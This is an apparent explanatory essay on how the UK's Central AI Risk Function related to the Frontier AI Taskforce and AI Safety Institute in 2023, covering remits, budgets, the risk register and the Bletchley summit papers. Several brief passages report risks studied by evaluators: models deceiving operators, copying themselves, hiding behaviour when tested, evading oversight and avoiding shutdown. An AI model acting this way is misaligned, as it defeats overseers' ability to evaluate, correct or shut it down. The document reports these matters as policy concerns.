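# The UK's Central AI Risk Function and its relation to the Frontier AI Taskforce and AI Safety Institute

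## Why did the UK set up two AI risk bodies in 2023?

The Central AI Risk Function (CAIRF, or the Risk Function) was a team of civil servants in the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Ministers announced it in September 2023 to identify, assess and monitor AI risks across the economy. DSIT also housed a second AI risk body, which began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and became the AI Safety Institute in November. Its researchers studied and tested the most advanced models. The Risk Function was part of a plan to regulate AI through existing regulators, while the Taskforce was created because the government wanted Britain to have its own capability in the newest models.

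A foundation model is one that developers train on vast amounts of data and can adapt to many tasks. Frontier AI means the most capable systems of the day, though DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Institute's founding paper, also includes narrower systems with a high potential for harm. An evaluation is a structured test of what a system can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards work. Horizon scanning is a systematic search for risks and developments that have not yet emerged. The Risk Function kept the AI Risk Register, which the minister Feryal Clark (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described as covering individual risks that AI could pose to the UK. A risk owner is the department, agency or regulator responsible for dealing with one of those risks.

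| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2023 | The government creates DSIT |
| 29 March 2023 | DSIT publishes its white paper on AI regulation |
| April 2023 | The government announces the Foundation Model Taskforce |
| June 2023 | Ian Hogarth becomes the Taskforce's chair |
| 7 September 2023 | DSIT renames it the Frontier AI Taskforce |
| 19 September 2023 | Ministers announce the Risk Function |
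| 26 October 2023 | The Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, announces the AI Safety Institute |
| 2 November 2023 | The government publishes the Institute's founding paper |

### Regulating AI without an AI regulator

The government abolished DSIT in July 2026, a little over three years after creating it, and the Institute was to join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, as Computer Weekly reported. In December 2023, DSIT's most senior official, Sarah Munby, told MPs that the department had a little over 2,000 staff, about 120 of them in teams that worked only on AI (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023).

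Within two months of the department's creation, its Secretary of State, Michelle Donelan, presented Parliament with a white paper setting out the government's proposals, DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). It relied on existing regulators, such as Ofcom for communications and the Information Commissioner's Office for data protection. DSIT gave them five principles to apply in their own fields: safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. The principles had no legal force. DSIT expected to give regulators a legal duty to have regard to them when parliamentary time allowed, but Donelan told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in December that there would be no AI bill in that session. She also defended the decision not to create a single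 AI regulator. She argued that because AI is used in every sector, a new body would duplicate much of what existing regulators did and take a long time to set up.

Such a scheme is weakest on risks that fall to no particular regulator, or to several at once. DSIT gave the example of a fictional insurer that uses an algorithm to set premiums. Data protection law, equality law, consumer law and the Financial Services and Markets Act could all apply, and the company might struggle to work out which did. The number of regulators makes this worse. The House of Lords' *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) put it at about 90 and said they varied widely in size and expertise.

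In 2022 the government had proposed only a small coordination layer to deal with this. Respondents wanted more, and the white paper's answer was a set of "central functions", tasks that central government would carry out in support of all the regulators:

- monitoring and evaluating how well the whole framework worked
- assessing and monitoring risks from AI across the economy
- horizon scanning and gap analysis
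- supporting testbeds and sandboxes, which help innovators bring new AI products to market
- education and awareness for businesses and the public
- keeping the UK's framework compatible with those of other countries

The House of Lords committee counted seven because it listed support for the coherent use of the principles separately. DSIT promised that none of this would replace or duplicate the regulators' work.

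The Risk Function was the first of these promises that DSIT acted on. In November 2023, DSIT's deputy director for AI regulation, Lizzie Greenhalgh, told peers that people who responded to the white paper liked the idea of regulating AI by context but also wanted somebody to keep an overview of all the risks (House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). She said DSIT therefore set up a central function, starting with the risk team. DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the formal response to the consultation published in February 2024, presented the new risk team as part of that central function. The junior minister Saqib Bhatti gave Parliament the same account that month (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

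This origin explains the team's wide remit. The white paper's examples of possible harm include a credit-scoring tool that treats applicants differently by race or gender, a chatbot that recommends a dangerous activity, and a novice hacker who uses a language model to write phishing emails. None of these requires a frontier model. Greenhalgh told the peers that her colleagues considered all AI risks, as well as factors outside the technology that drive risk, such as how widely people adopt it and how vulnerable society is.

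### From adopting AI to testing it

The Taskforce had different origins. In December 2022 the AI Council, a committee of outside experts that advised the government, wrote to the science minister asking for an action plan to secure an advantage in large language models, the kind of foundation model behind ChatGPT. In April 2023 it followed up with a briefing paper on what a national capability in foundation models should deliver. Both documents appear in a list of the committee's work, *AI Council*.

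Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords committee, raised the suggestion that ministers had created the Taskforce because the council had failed to alert them to the technology. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, rejected this, and Greenhalgh said that the council's insights had helped to drive the Taskforce's creation. The council's letter of December 2022 is decent evidence for their view, since it was sent months before the Taskforce existed.

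The government put £100 million into the Taskforce. In a written statement of 19 September 2023, ministers said the money was paying for experts "to help the UK adopt the next generation of safe AI" (UK Parliament, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update*, 2023). This describes a programme for spreading the technology, with safety as a condition.

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the Taskforce in June, and by the autumn ministers were describing its origin and purpose differently. When an MP asked how many AI researchers worked in the department, ministers replied that there were 14, all in the Taskforce, according to the answer reproduced on Parallel Parliament. They added that the Prime Minister had launched the Taskforce in June to build a research team that could evaluate risk at the frontier of AI. They did not mention the April announcement or the goal of AI adoption.

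The renaming on 7 September was part of the same shift. Ministers said the new name acknowledged the Taskforce's role in evaluating frontier risk and systems that could threaten public safety and global security. But the Taskforce's work had changed less than its name, and twelve days later ministers still expected its staff to develop safety research, strengthen the UK's AI capability and put frontier models to use in the public sector.

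Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that in November the Institute took over the safety research and evaluations, while the work on public-sector uses and national capability stayed in DSIT as ordinary policy. In a letter to Baroness Stowell, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, Donelan (2023) gave three reasons why the state should do the testing. Developers' own safety research followed no common standard. Evaluations that touched national security needed very sensitive knowledge and could expose private companies to legal trouble, so only governments could run them. Governments also could not write good policy for a technology they understood poorly. She added that the Institute would not be a regulator and would not determine government regulation.

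The Lords committee was unimpressed by all the relabelling. When Camrose told it on 28 November that the Institute had existed in its present form for only about a month, Baroness Harding replied that this was because its name had changed twice. "Well, no, its form has also been changed," he answered. He was right about November, when the body became permanent and shed two of its three jobs. His answer fits September badly, because ministers announced no change of structure with the new name. (A fourth name, the AI Security Institute, followed in February 2025.)

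Stowell complained more broadly that the white paper had stressed opportunity, but that the emphasis moved to safety after the Taskforce was set up. Camrose conceded that the emphasis had shifted, but blamed the white paper's tone and defended its content. His defence has some merit, since safety is the first of the white paper's five principles and risk assessment was among the central functions from the start. It explains less well why the Taskforce's stated purpose changed within six months from helping the country adopt AI to identifying its risks.

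### The two bodies side by side

The statement of 19 September announced the Risk Function in only two sentences, in the part on regulation, but described the Taskforce in five paragraphs under its own heading.

| | Risk Function | Taskforce |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Identify, measure and monitor existing and emerging AI risks; find gaps in the government's approach | Develop safety research, strengthen UK AI capability, deliver public-sector uses of frontier models |
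| Leadership | Ministers named nobody | Ian Hogarth as chair, Yarin Gal as research director, seven external advisers |
| Reporting line | Ministers gave none, beyond placing it in DSIT | A senior DSIT official oversaw its civil servants and reported to the permanent secretary |
| Money | Ministers gave no figure | £100 million |
| Staff | Ministers gave no figure | Ministers gave no total; an answer that autumn put the researchers at 14 |

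The Taskforce's choice of advisers shows what kind of risk it was concerned with. Three of the seven held national security posts: the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, the deputy national security adviser and the chief scientific adviser for national security. Two were AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative for the upcoming AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, joined as vice-chair to link the Taskforce's work to the summit preparations. The seventh was Dame Helen Stokes-Lampard, a former chair of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges.

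Both bodies answered to the same ministry, but the Taskforce had a more direct reporting line to its leadership. In September 2023 the Taskforce reported through the permanent secretary, who was responsible for the department's spending as its accounting officer. By May 2024 its successor, the Institute, reported directly to the Secretary of State, as Camrose (2024) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence*. The Risk Function sat among the department's policy teams. The only link between the two bodies in the September statement was that the Risk Function would draw on expertise from government, industry and academia, "including the Taskforce".

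Harding asked for the missing figures at the November hearing. Camrose said the Institute's budget was about £65 million a year for the rest of the decade, or £400 million in total, on condition that it kept showing its value. When Harding asked about the Risk Function's budget and headcount, Greenhalgh did not know the budget and gave no headcount, but she described a team of economists, AI forecasters and people from regulators and legal backgrounds. Greenhalgh offered to write with details, and a follow-up from Camrose dated 8 December appeared the next month as Camrose (2024), *Letter to the Chair from Viscount Camrose*.

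The House of Lords committee reported in February 2024 that the central functions had 23 staff, ten of whom worked on evaluating risk. Bhatti (2024) confirmed the figure of ten that month in a second answer, titled *Artificial Intelligence*. He compared them with roughly 200 officials in the AI Policy Directorate and the Institute together, which makes the Risk Function about one in twenty. He also pointed to teams in at least 15 other departments that worked on AI risks within their own remits. Donelan (2024) reported that the Institute had hired 30 technical experts by April 2024.

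The available sources don't give a budget for the Risk Function. The September statement did not include one, Greenhalgh could not supply one, and the committee's account of the department's reply gives only headcount. But ten officials cost far less than £65 million a year, so the two bodies probably differed much more in funding than in staff.

The committee called the pace of the whole regulatory side "inadequate" and blamed "prioritisation choices". Regulators who gave evidence in November 2023 did not seem to know what was happening with the central teams the white paper had promised eight months earlier, and a director at Ofcom was still unclear what shape they would take. The committee complained mainly about the teams meant to support and coordinate regulators, which DSIT had left until after the risk team.

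## How was the work divided between the Risk Function and the Institute?

The Institute tested AI models. The Risk Function was meant to use its results, and whatever else officials learned about AI, to work out which risks the country faced and who in government should deal with them. Camrose told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in November 2023 that the bodies were "two different things", but he distinguished them awkwardly, describing a Risk Function that scanned for emerging risks while concentrating on today's technology, and an Institute with "more of a leadership role". Greenhalgh said at the same hearing that the Risk Function considered all AI risks, which fits ministers' later answers better. In those answers, ministers distinguished the two bodies by the kind of work they did, not by how new the technology was.

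### From a possible harm to a risk owner

Ministers described the Risk Function's process in fragments, spread over several parliamentary answers and the white paper response of February 2024. Put together, the fragments give six steps:

1. Officials identified a risk. DSIT expected its team to examine AI risks continuously, and planned a consultation in 2024 to catch any that the register had missed.
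2. They assessed it. Feryal Clark told Parliament that the register helped the government reduce the "impact and likelihood" of risks, so officials presumably estimated both. She did not describe a scoring method.
3. They entered it on the register, which covered risks to national security, the economy and society. DSIT wanted regulators, departments and outside groups to use the register as "a single source of truth on AI risks".
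4. They found a risk owner. Bhatti said the Risk Function identified owners across government, while DSIT itself would be responsible for mitigations that cut across departments.
5. They monitored the risk, and also whether the measures that government and regulators had taken against it were working.
6. They looked for gaps: risks that fell between regulators' remits, or that existing rules failed to control.

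The Risk Function ran the process, but at the fourth step responsibility passed to the risk's owner, who had to act on the risk. In a follow-up answer published by UK Parliament, ministers called this "a cross-Government effort" in which DSIT worked "in partnership" with the departments, agencies and regulators that owned risks. They did not mention any power to make an owner accept a risk or spend money on it. Without such a power, the Risk Function had to rely on persuasion and on other officials seeing that a risk was going unmanaged.

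In that question, the MP had asked how many risks DSIT had identified and how many of those it had put on the register. Ministers gave neither number, so their answer didn't show how many of the identified risks officials had left out.

The first step is the hardest to do well. Lord Kamall, a member of the Lords committee, asked whether officials would "just sit there and wait" for information or go out and look for it. Camrose promised to engage continuously with innovators, civil society and academics. He admitted that the Risk Function might still fail to think of something, "but their role is to make sure that they think of everything". That would be hard for a team of ten. The Government Digital Service's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* encourages departments to keep a central log of their AI risks and share it with the Risk Function. This is more practical, because the people who run a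 system will often notice its faults before a central team does.

The government's case for waiting to legislate relied on the search for gaps. Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who chaired the Commons science committee, told PoliticsHome that ministers would have to speed up regulation if a gap emerged in regulators' powers. He thought the central function was designed to keep track of such gaps. DSIT also promised to review regulators' powers with the departments concerned, and to set up a steering committee of government and regulator representatives by spring 2024.

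### The Institute's three functions and its limits

DSIT gave the Institute three functions in its founding paper: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing foundational safety research and exchanging information.

The early evaluations were to cover four areas. Evaluators would test for dual-use capabilities that a malicious person could turn to harm, such as help with cybercrime or with biological and chemical science. They would assess societal impacts, including manipulation, biased outputs and effects on democracy. They would attack systems to test their safeguards. They would also look for signs that people could lose control of a system, such as an ability to deceive its operators or copy itself.

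DSIT did not expect evaluations to be enough. Evaluators can underestimate a system, because their failure to get it to do something is weak evidence that others will fail too. Part of the research was therefore meant to improve evaluations and work out what claims a given test can support. The rest was meant to produce safety methods that companies were neglecting and tools for governance, such as ways to analyse training data for bias.

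Information exchange was meant to help developers share what they knew about their systems. They had no clear channel for telling the government, and competition law and worries about intellectual property limited what they could tell each other. DSIT thought the Institute could act as a trusted intermediary. DSIT also considered supporting a process for academics and the public to report harms from AI systems already in use.

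The Institute had limited powers despite its broad subject. It was not a regulator, would not designate any system as "safe", and would not be responsible for decisions about release. It would not certify systems because evaluations can miss dangerous capabilities, so a government certificate of safety would imply more certainty than the evidence supports. DSIT hoped the Institute's work would help governments and companies make better-informed decisions and provide an early warning of the most concerning risks.

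The companies gave the Institute access to their models voluntarily. The Bishop of Leeds asked Camrose what sanction a business would face if it declined the government's safety suggestions. Camrose replied that the business might be breaking an existing rule, in which case existing sanctions applied. If not, he said, its refusal would be evidence that the government needed to regulate. So a developer could release a model even after the Institute had found a dangerous capability in it, unless an existing law prohibited the release.

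This made it important for another part of government to receive the findings. DSIT wrote in the founding paper that the Institute would work with functions such as the Risk Function "to feed up to date information from the frontier" into government. Sam Cannicott, a deputy director at DSIT, told peers that really only industry was evaluating frontier models at the time. He said the Institute's independent view would be "a crucial input into the wider risk work".

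DSIT described findings passing in one direction, from the Institute to the Risk Function. It did not describe a right for the Risk Function to commission a test or to see results that a company considered confidential. Findings could also go to developers as well as to the register, and a flaw that a developer fixed before release might never need a risk owner. Donelan told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in February 2024 that when the Institute examined models it would identify risks "so that the developers can fix them".

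The Taskforce's policy work on public-sector uses and national capability stayed in DSIT, but responsibility for some of these areas soon shifted again. By February 2024 the government had an AI incubator, run from the Cabinet Office and No. 10, to apply AI in public services. Donelan said its staff would also examine whether Britain needed a sovereign large language model, one built for the state's own use.

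### Two illustrations: a cyberattack and a hiring tool

No register entry has come to light in public, so both of these cases are illustrations built from the published process.

Suppose the Institute tests a new model and finds that it can guide a novice through breaking into a company's network. The Institute tells the developer, who can try to strengthen the safeguards, and the Risk Function. Officials there consider what cannot be learned from the test, including how many would-be attackers will have access to the model, which industries have weak defences, and how much damage an attack would do. They enter the risk on the register and look for an owner. The Home Office is a plausible owner because it is responsible for crime policy, and the National Cyber Security Centre could supply technical advice. The Risk Function then checks whether the owner's measures are working.

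In practice, the Institute can pass on a warning without waiting for the register. A minister told peers in January 2026 that the Institute worked with the Home Office, the National Cyber Security Centre and other security bodies to share its evidence on the most serious risks, according to the House of Lords' *Superintelligent AI* (2026). A direct channel is quicker, and it suits evidence that few people are cleared to see. The register could add a record of who had accepted responsibility for a risk, and a team to ask them later what they had done about it.

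Suppose employers buy software to sort job applications, and it marks down women's CVs. The software might be a simple statistical model, years behind the frontier, so the Institute would have no particular reason to test it. But a rejected applicant might complain to a regulator, or a department that uses the software might record the problem in its own log of AI risks. Either report could lead the Risk Function to put biased hiring software on the register without the Institute's help.

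Finding an owner is harder here than in the cyberattack case. In the white paper response, DSIT promised guidance on AI in recruitment for spring 2024 and said it was working on AI bias with the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Information Commissioner's Office. Equality law, data protection law and DSIT's guidance each cover part of the problem. Each body could deal with its own part and assume that another is handling the rest, which a named risk owner is supposed to prevent.

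The two bodies' remits also overlapped in the hiring case. The Institute's first remit included biased outputs and systemic discrimination, though it later dropped bias. It also covered narrow systems with a high potential for harm. If the hiring software ran on a frontier model, the Institute could have tested that model for bias while the Risk Function tracked the same bias as a risk to job applicants. Donelan told peers in February 2024 that bias and discrimination were "very live and front and centre" in the government's thinking about the Institute's work.

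This need not have been wasteful, because the two bodies would have answered different questions. An evaluation can show how often a model prefers one kind of name to another, but not how many employers use the model or whether the law already gives rejected applicants a remedy. But the published division of labour depended on the two teams talking to each other, and DSIT gave little detail about how they would do this.

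### The case for three lines of defence

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank that works on extreme risks, endorsed the central function. *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, CLTR's response to the white paper consultation, recommended designing the function around the "three lines of defence" model, which is common in finance and other industries. CLTR argued that the government needed to see where risk management had gaps, as well as where the risks came from.

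The model separates managing a risk, supervising those who manage it, and auditing the whole arrangement. Ord (2021), in *Proposal for a New 'Three Lines of Defence' Approach*, had already worked out a version for the British government. Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed the following lines:

- Small units inside departments would own extreme risks and manage them from day to day. One of the eight units would handle AI.
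- A Chief Risk Officer, with an office of specialists, would assign risks to ministers, check that departments' plans were good enough and hold the ministers to account.
- An independent institute outside government would audit the system and advise the Chief Risk Officer.

The roles are separate because people judge their own work generously. In Ord's paper, an analysis by two researchers affiliated with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) found that there was no set process or oversight mechanism to ensure departments' risk plans were adequate. Britain's plan for a flu pandemic, for example, did not provide for a lockdown. CSER's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy* contains the same recommendation, with a different government body in charge of each line. CSER considered it fundamental to distinguish clearly between the supervisor and the independent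 reviewer.

The 2023 arrangement had the first line of defence and part of the second. Risk owners managed risks, and the Risk Function assigned and monitored them, though without the seniority or powers that Ord wanted for a Chief Risk Officer. There was no obvious third line. The Institute's experts tested companies' models but did not audit the government's handling of risk, and the Institute was part of DSIT. The Risk Function was supposed to evaluate whether the government's measures worked, but DSIT was responsible for the cross-cutting measures, so the Risk Function's officials would have been evaluating their own department's work on those.

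Camrose, speaking for the government, told peers that relying on existing regulators, with support from central bodies, let ministers move at speed "without setting up too many brand-new bodies" and reduced the risk that new bodies would overlap confusingly with old ones. DSIT itself planned to monitor and evaluate the system, and would consult on its plan for doing so in spring 2024. It was also considering a risk management framework like that of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

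This is a good argument against a new AI regulator but a weaker one against an auditor, which would not have regulated anybody. Cost was hardly an obstacle either. Ord priced all three lines at £4.12 million a year, covering every extreme risk from pandemics to power grid failures, plus a similar sum for the Chief Risk Officer to spend on the first changes. Together these came to about an eighth of the Institute's annual budget.

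### Did the Taskforce bypass the white paper?

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a law professor at the University of Bristol, objected to the Taskforce before either the Risk Function or the Institute existed. In *What's the rush* (2023), he argued that the biggest developments in British AI policy were happening outside the white paper's model and displacing it, "both in terms of funding, and practical power". Under-resourced regulators had been given the job of dealing with AI's harms, while the new money went to the Taskforce and to research projects.

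Sanchez-Graells seems to have been wrong to complain that the white paper did not mention the Taskforce. Baroness Stowell said at a House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee hearing in February 2024 that the white paper had referred to £100 million for a foundation model taskforce. He also asked how ministers would coordinate the Taskforce with a separate £31 million research centre on trustworthy AI, so that the two did not duplicate each other's work or leave the same gaps. He blamed the haste on the Prime Minister's wish to host a summit before an election. He was also shocked that the Taskforce's chair had invited people to get involved through a Google form when the project had up to £100 million to spend.

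Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) explained the same split more charitably. *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, their joint paper from the Alan Turing Institute and CLTR, described an "apparent divergence" between the white paper and senior ministers' talk of AI safety, and attributed it to a lack of clarity and consensus about what the risks were and how to categorise them.

DSIT wrote that the Institute's work would inform and complement the approach in the earlier white paper. Camrose argued that ministers should legislate on the basis of evidence, that no such evidence yet existed for frontier AI anywhere in the world, and that the government was paying to acquire it. Greenhalgh added that voluntary agreements let the Institute "crack on" at once, whereas a law would have taken much longer.

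Sanchez-Graells was right about funding. In February 2024 DSIT announced £10 million to help regulators build their AI skills and tools, a tenth of what the Taskforce had received. Split evenly among the 14 bodies that DSIT asked for AI plans, it would have come to about £700,000 each. When asked about the budgets of agencies countering AI harms, Donelan cited existing regulators and this fund. Harding told her it "sounded like no, they do not have more money".

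His claim about power is only partly right. Regulators kept all their legal powers, and neither the Taskforce nor the Institute gained any. But by February 2024 DSIT accepted that highly capable general-purpose systems posed a particular challenge for regulation by context, because one model can end up in products that many regulators oversee. The department made a case for future binding requirements on the few companies that develop these systems, and Donelan wrote that the Institute's experts would have "a crucial role to play" as the government worked out its approach.

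## Who looked ahead for frontier risks before and at the Bletchley Park summit?

Several parts of government looked ahead for frontier risks, but the Risk Function has no documented role in the results. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which provides scientific advice across government, wrote the longest-range study, with scenarios for 2030. The Taskforce prepared technical demonstrations for the summit. The government also published a general discussion paper and a security assessment, neither of which names an author. The white paper had suggested that this work would be more centralised.

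### What the white paper assigned

In the white paper, the UK government listed horizon scanning and risk assessment as separate central functions, but both involved looking ahead. Horizon scanners would watch for new trends and opportunities in AI, bring together companies, academics and frontier researchers, and help the risk assessors identify and prioritise new risks. The risk assessors' job included frontier risks from the start, as they would also monitor future risks, including unlikely ones with a very high impact. The government's examples were biosecurity risks and existential risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at most cognitive tasks.

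The government did not name a team for either function. It would deliver all the central functions itself at first, and might later hand them to an independent body. It also wanted to use others' existing work, such as horizon scanning by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which several regulators coordinate.

The Risk Function took on risk assessment in September. Ministers do not appear to have announced a separate team for horizon scanning, but Camrose included it when he described the Risk Function to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in November, so the two tasks seem to have been merged, at least for risks. His remark that the team focused on today's technology is hard to reconcile with the white paper's example of AGI.

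Ministers had meanwhile disbanded their committee of outside advisers, the AI Council. Camrose said that the members' terms had ended and that a body built around quarterly meetings was too slow for AI. DSIT replaced it with a pool of experts whom officials could consult when needed.

### What the summit was for

On 4 September the UK government published five objectives for the AI Safety Summit, which took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November:

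1. a shared understanding of the risks from frontier AI and of the need to act
2. a process for continuing international collaboration on frontier AI safety
3. measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer
4. areas for joint safety research, including evaluations and new standards
5. a demonstration of how safe development would let people use AI for good around the world

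According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the event, delegates would focus on the risks of misuse, such as AI-assisted biological or cyber attacks, and of losing control over advanced systems. They could also consider a few narrow systems with dangerous capabilities. The government left misinformation, bias and mass automation to other international forums and, in Britain, to the work it had announced in the white paper.

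The Risk Function was the first part of that white paper work to exist, so the government in effect left the wider risks to it and focused the summit on frontier risks. This is an inference, since ministers did not describe the split in those terms, and the Risk Function's remit also included frontier risks. The government did not keep strictly to the split, since its press release *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* added election disruption, bias, crime and online safety to the summit's subjects.

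The summit had room for only about 100 participants, so the government held four official events beforehand with outside partners. The Royal Society's event, on 25 October, was about horizon scanning. Senior scientists were to identify AI safety risks across their many disciplines, especially in the short to medium term, according to the van der Schaar Lab's *Royal Society & UK Government workshop on AI safety* (2023). Computer Weekly reported that a panel at the event discussed the recent emphasis on existential risks. The government wanted the four events to inform its summit planning, but it published its own risk papers within a day of the Royal Society event, so the scientists' discussion came too late to shape them.

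### Matt Clifford's two roles

Sunak's two representatives for the summit were Matt Clifford, co-founder of the start-up investor Entrepreneur First, and Jonathan Black, a former senior diplomat. Reuters' *Britain sets priorities for November global AI safety summit* (2023) describes them as leading the preparations. In early September they began discussions with other countries and some of the frontier AI companies.

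The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced Clifford's second role, as vice-chair of its advisory board, in its first progress report on 7 September. Hogarth, who wrote the report, presented the appointment as a sign of how well the government was coordinating its work on frontier AI. Clifford was now both helping to negotiate the summit and advising the researchers preparing evidence for it.

The Taskforce had other links to Downing Street. Hogarth reported jointly to the Prime Minister and Donelan, and the Taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, had run the Prime Minister's domestic private office. Ministers announced no comparable link between the summit and the Risk Function.

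This was a sensible way to prepare a summit eight weeks away. It also meant a small, closely connected group influenced both the risks delegates would discuss and the evidence they would see.

### What the Taskforce contributed

The Taskforce studied what models could do and might soon be able to do. It planned to work on risks "just beyond the frontier" with ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems could copy themselves and adapt. Another partner, Apollo Research, helped it study how people might lose control of AI systems.

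In the Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report, dated 30 October 2023, Hogarth also expected that in the first half of 2024 a handful of companies would finish training models that could bring another significant jump in capabilities. By the date of the report, the Taskforce and the summit team in DSIT had held ministerial or senior-level discussions with more than 30 countries.

The Taskforce's researchers planned ten-minute demonstrations for the summit on four subjects: misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Hogarth (2024) confirmed in *AI Safety Institute* that the demonstrations opened the event. The researchers probably relied mainly on models that companies had already released. Several large companies had promised in June to give the Taskforce early and deeper access to their models, but in late October Hogarth said his team was still working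 with them to secure it. He announced the start of pre-deployment testing only in February 2024.

### The general discussion paper

The UK government published its discussion paper and two annexes a week before the summit. The main paper, *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), has no named author. Eight outside experts reviewed it but provided only comments. Two of them, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, also sat on the Taskforce's advisory board, but this is not evidence that the Taskforce wrote the paper.

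The paper reviewed published research and used past trends to assess what might come next. Over the previous decade, the computing power used to train AI systems had grown by a factor of 55 million. Better algorithms had also roughly halved the computing power needed for vision and language models each year. The paper forecast that rapid progress would continue for several years, but warned that developers could predict a model's average performance much better than its ability at a specific real-world task. Researchers and users often found capabilities that developers had missed in testing before release.

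The paper covers societal harms, misuse and loss of control, and concludes that AI risk needs more research. It acknowledges that some experts think certain risks are overstated, but it focuses on evidence for risks, so it is more useful as a list of possible dangers than as an estimate of how likely they are.

### The security assessment

The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* looked only about 18 months ahead and left out military uses. It used numerical ranges to define its probability terms, such as 25–35% for "unlikely" and 80–90% for "highly likely".

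*Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025* predicted that generative AI would amplify existing risks more than it created new ones. It rated cyberattacks, fraud and other digital risks as the most likely to materialise and the highest in impact, though it expected risks to politics and society to become as significant by 2025. It rated fully automated hacking as unlikely by then. Terrorists might use generative AI to plan attacks, but sophisticated physical attacks would still require materials that were hard to get. The paper also rated it highly likely that governments would lack full insight into companies' progress, which is an argument for the sort of access the Taskforce was seeking.

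This assessment drew partly on intelligence assessments. Hogarth later wrote that the government had taken the "unusual decision" to publish previously classified information before the summit. Intelligence analysts therefore probably contributed, but the government did not say which organisation wrote the assessment.

### GO-Science's scenarios for 2030

GO-Science wrote the other annex, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), and explained its methods in more detail. Between April and September 2023, its staff did desk research and consulted more than 50 experts, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. They also built scenarios with more than 30 experts from industry and academia and with officials from many departments.

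The staff began with five important and very uncertain factors: how capable AI would become, who would control and have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how well countries would cooperate. They then worked out which combinations were plausible. They left new government policies out of the scenarios so that policymakers could test their ideas against them, and deliberately included no largely benign future. GO-Science's fuller version, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), gives each scenario scores from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

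| Scenario | What happens by 2030 | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable advanced AI | Open-source developers release autonomous agents; misuse and accidents follow | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| AI disrupts the workforce | Companies automate jobs with capable narrow systems, and the public turns against them | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | Many moderately capable systems spread, and criminals use them for fraud | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
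| Advanced AI on a knife edge | A company launches an apparent AGI that nobody can test for every use | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| AI disappoints | Progress slows and investors look elsewhere | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

In the knife-edge scenario, the system passes the agreed checks, but evaluators cannot tell whether it is hiding some of its behaviour because it recognises that it is being tested. That possibility was awkward for a government about to fund evaluations.

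GO-Science found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future frontier AI. Many of the experts thought such a threat highly unlikely, because a system would have to outpace human countermeasures, gain control of critical systems and avoid being shut down. Their estimates of when AGI would arrive ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. GO-Science also pointed out that many of those predicting early AGI had a commercial interest in it.

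The experts agreed more about which capabilities would be most worrying. These included autonomy, evading human oversight, cooperating with other AI systems and self-improvement, but there were no agreed tests for them.

In the UK government paper on future risks, GO-Science also argued that dealing with today's harms was good preparation for some future ones, and that neglecting clear near-term risks for the sake of unpredictable ones would be inefficient. This is a good reason for the people who keep a register of present risks to work closely with those who study frontier AI.

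GO-Science acknowledged that it had developed the scenarios quickly for the summit and might have missed evidence or perspectives. The fuller version, dated January 2024, includes the results of a small public engagement exercise, in which participants prioritised safety over capability.

### Where the Risk Function fitted in

The acknowledgements in the October papers do not mention the Risk Function. GO-Science thanked officials from 18 public bodies, including DSIT, but did not name their teams, so some of the Risk Function's future staff may have helped. The Risk Function may be missing because ministers announced it in the same month that GO-Science finished its research.

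The Risk Function had yet to deliver its first major product in November, when Baroness Harding asked what it would produce over the next six months. Greenhalgh pointed to a white paper commitment to publish a risk register about a year after March 2023. In a September statement to the UK Parliament, ministers said they had delayed their response to the white paper consultation until after the summit so that they could take its outcomes into account. They expected the summit to inform the regulatory work, but did not describe a role for the Risk Function in preparing for the summit.

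The countries at Bletchley agreed to a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. DSIT commissioned Bengio to chair the writing group and placed its secretariat in the new Institute. The writers would summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations. This gave the Institute, rather than the Risk Function, a continuing role in the international work on future risks.

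| Task, March to November 2023 | Documented role | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-looking papers | GO-Science wrote the study of risks to 2030; the general paper has no named author | DSIT probably coordinated the general paper, because it housed the summit team |
| Technical testing | The Taskforce and its partners prepared research and demonstrations | They probably worked mostly with released models |
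| Risk register | The Risk Function was responsible for it | Its staff could have used the October papers, but no account of their doing so has come to light |
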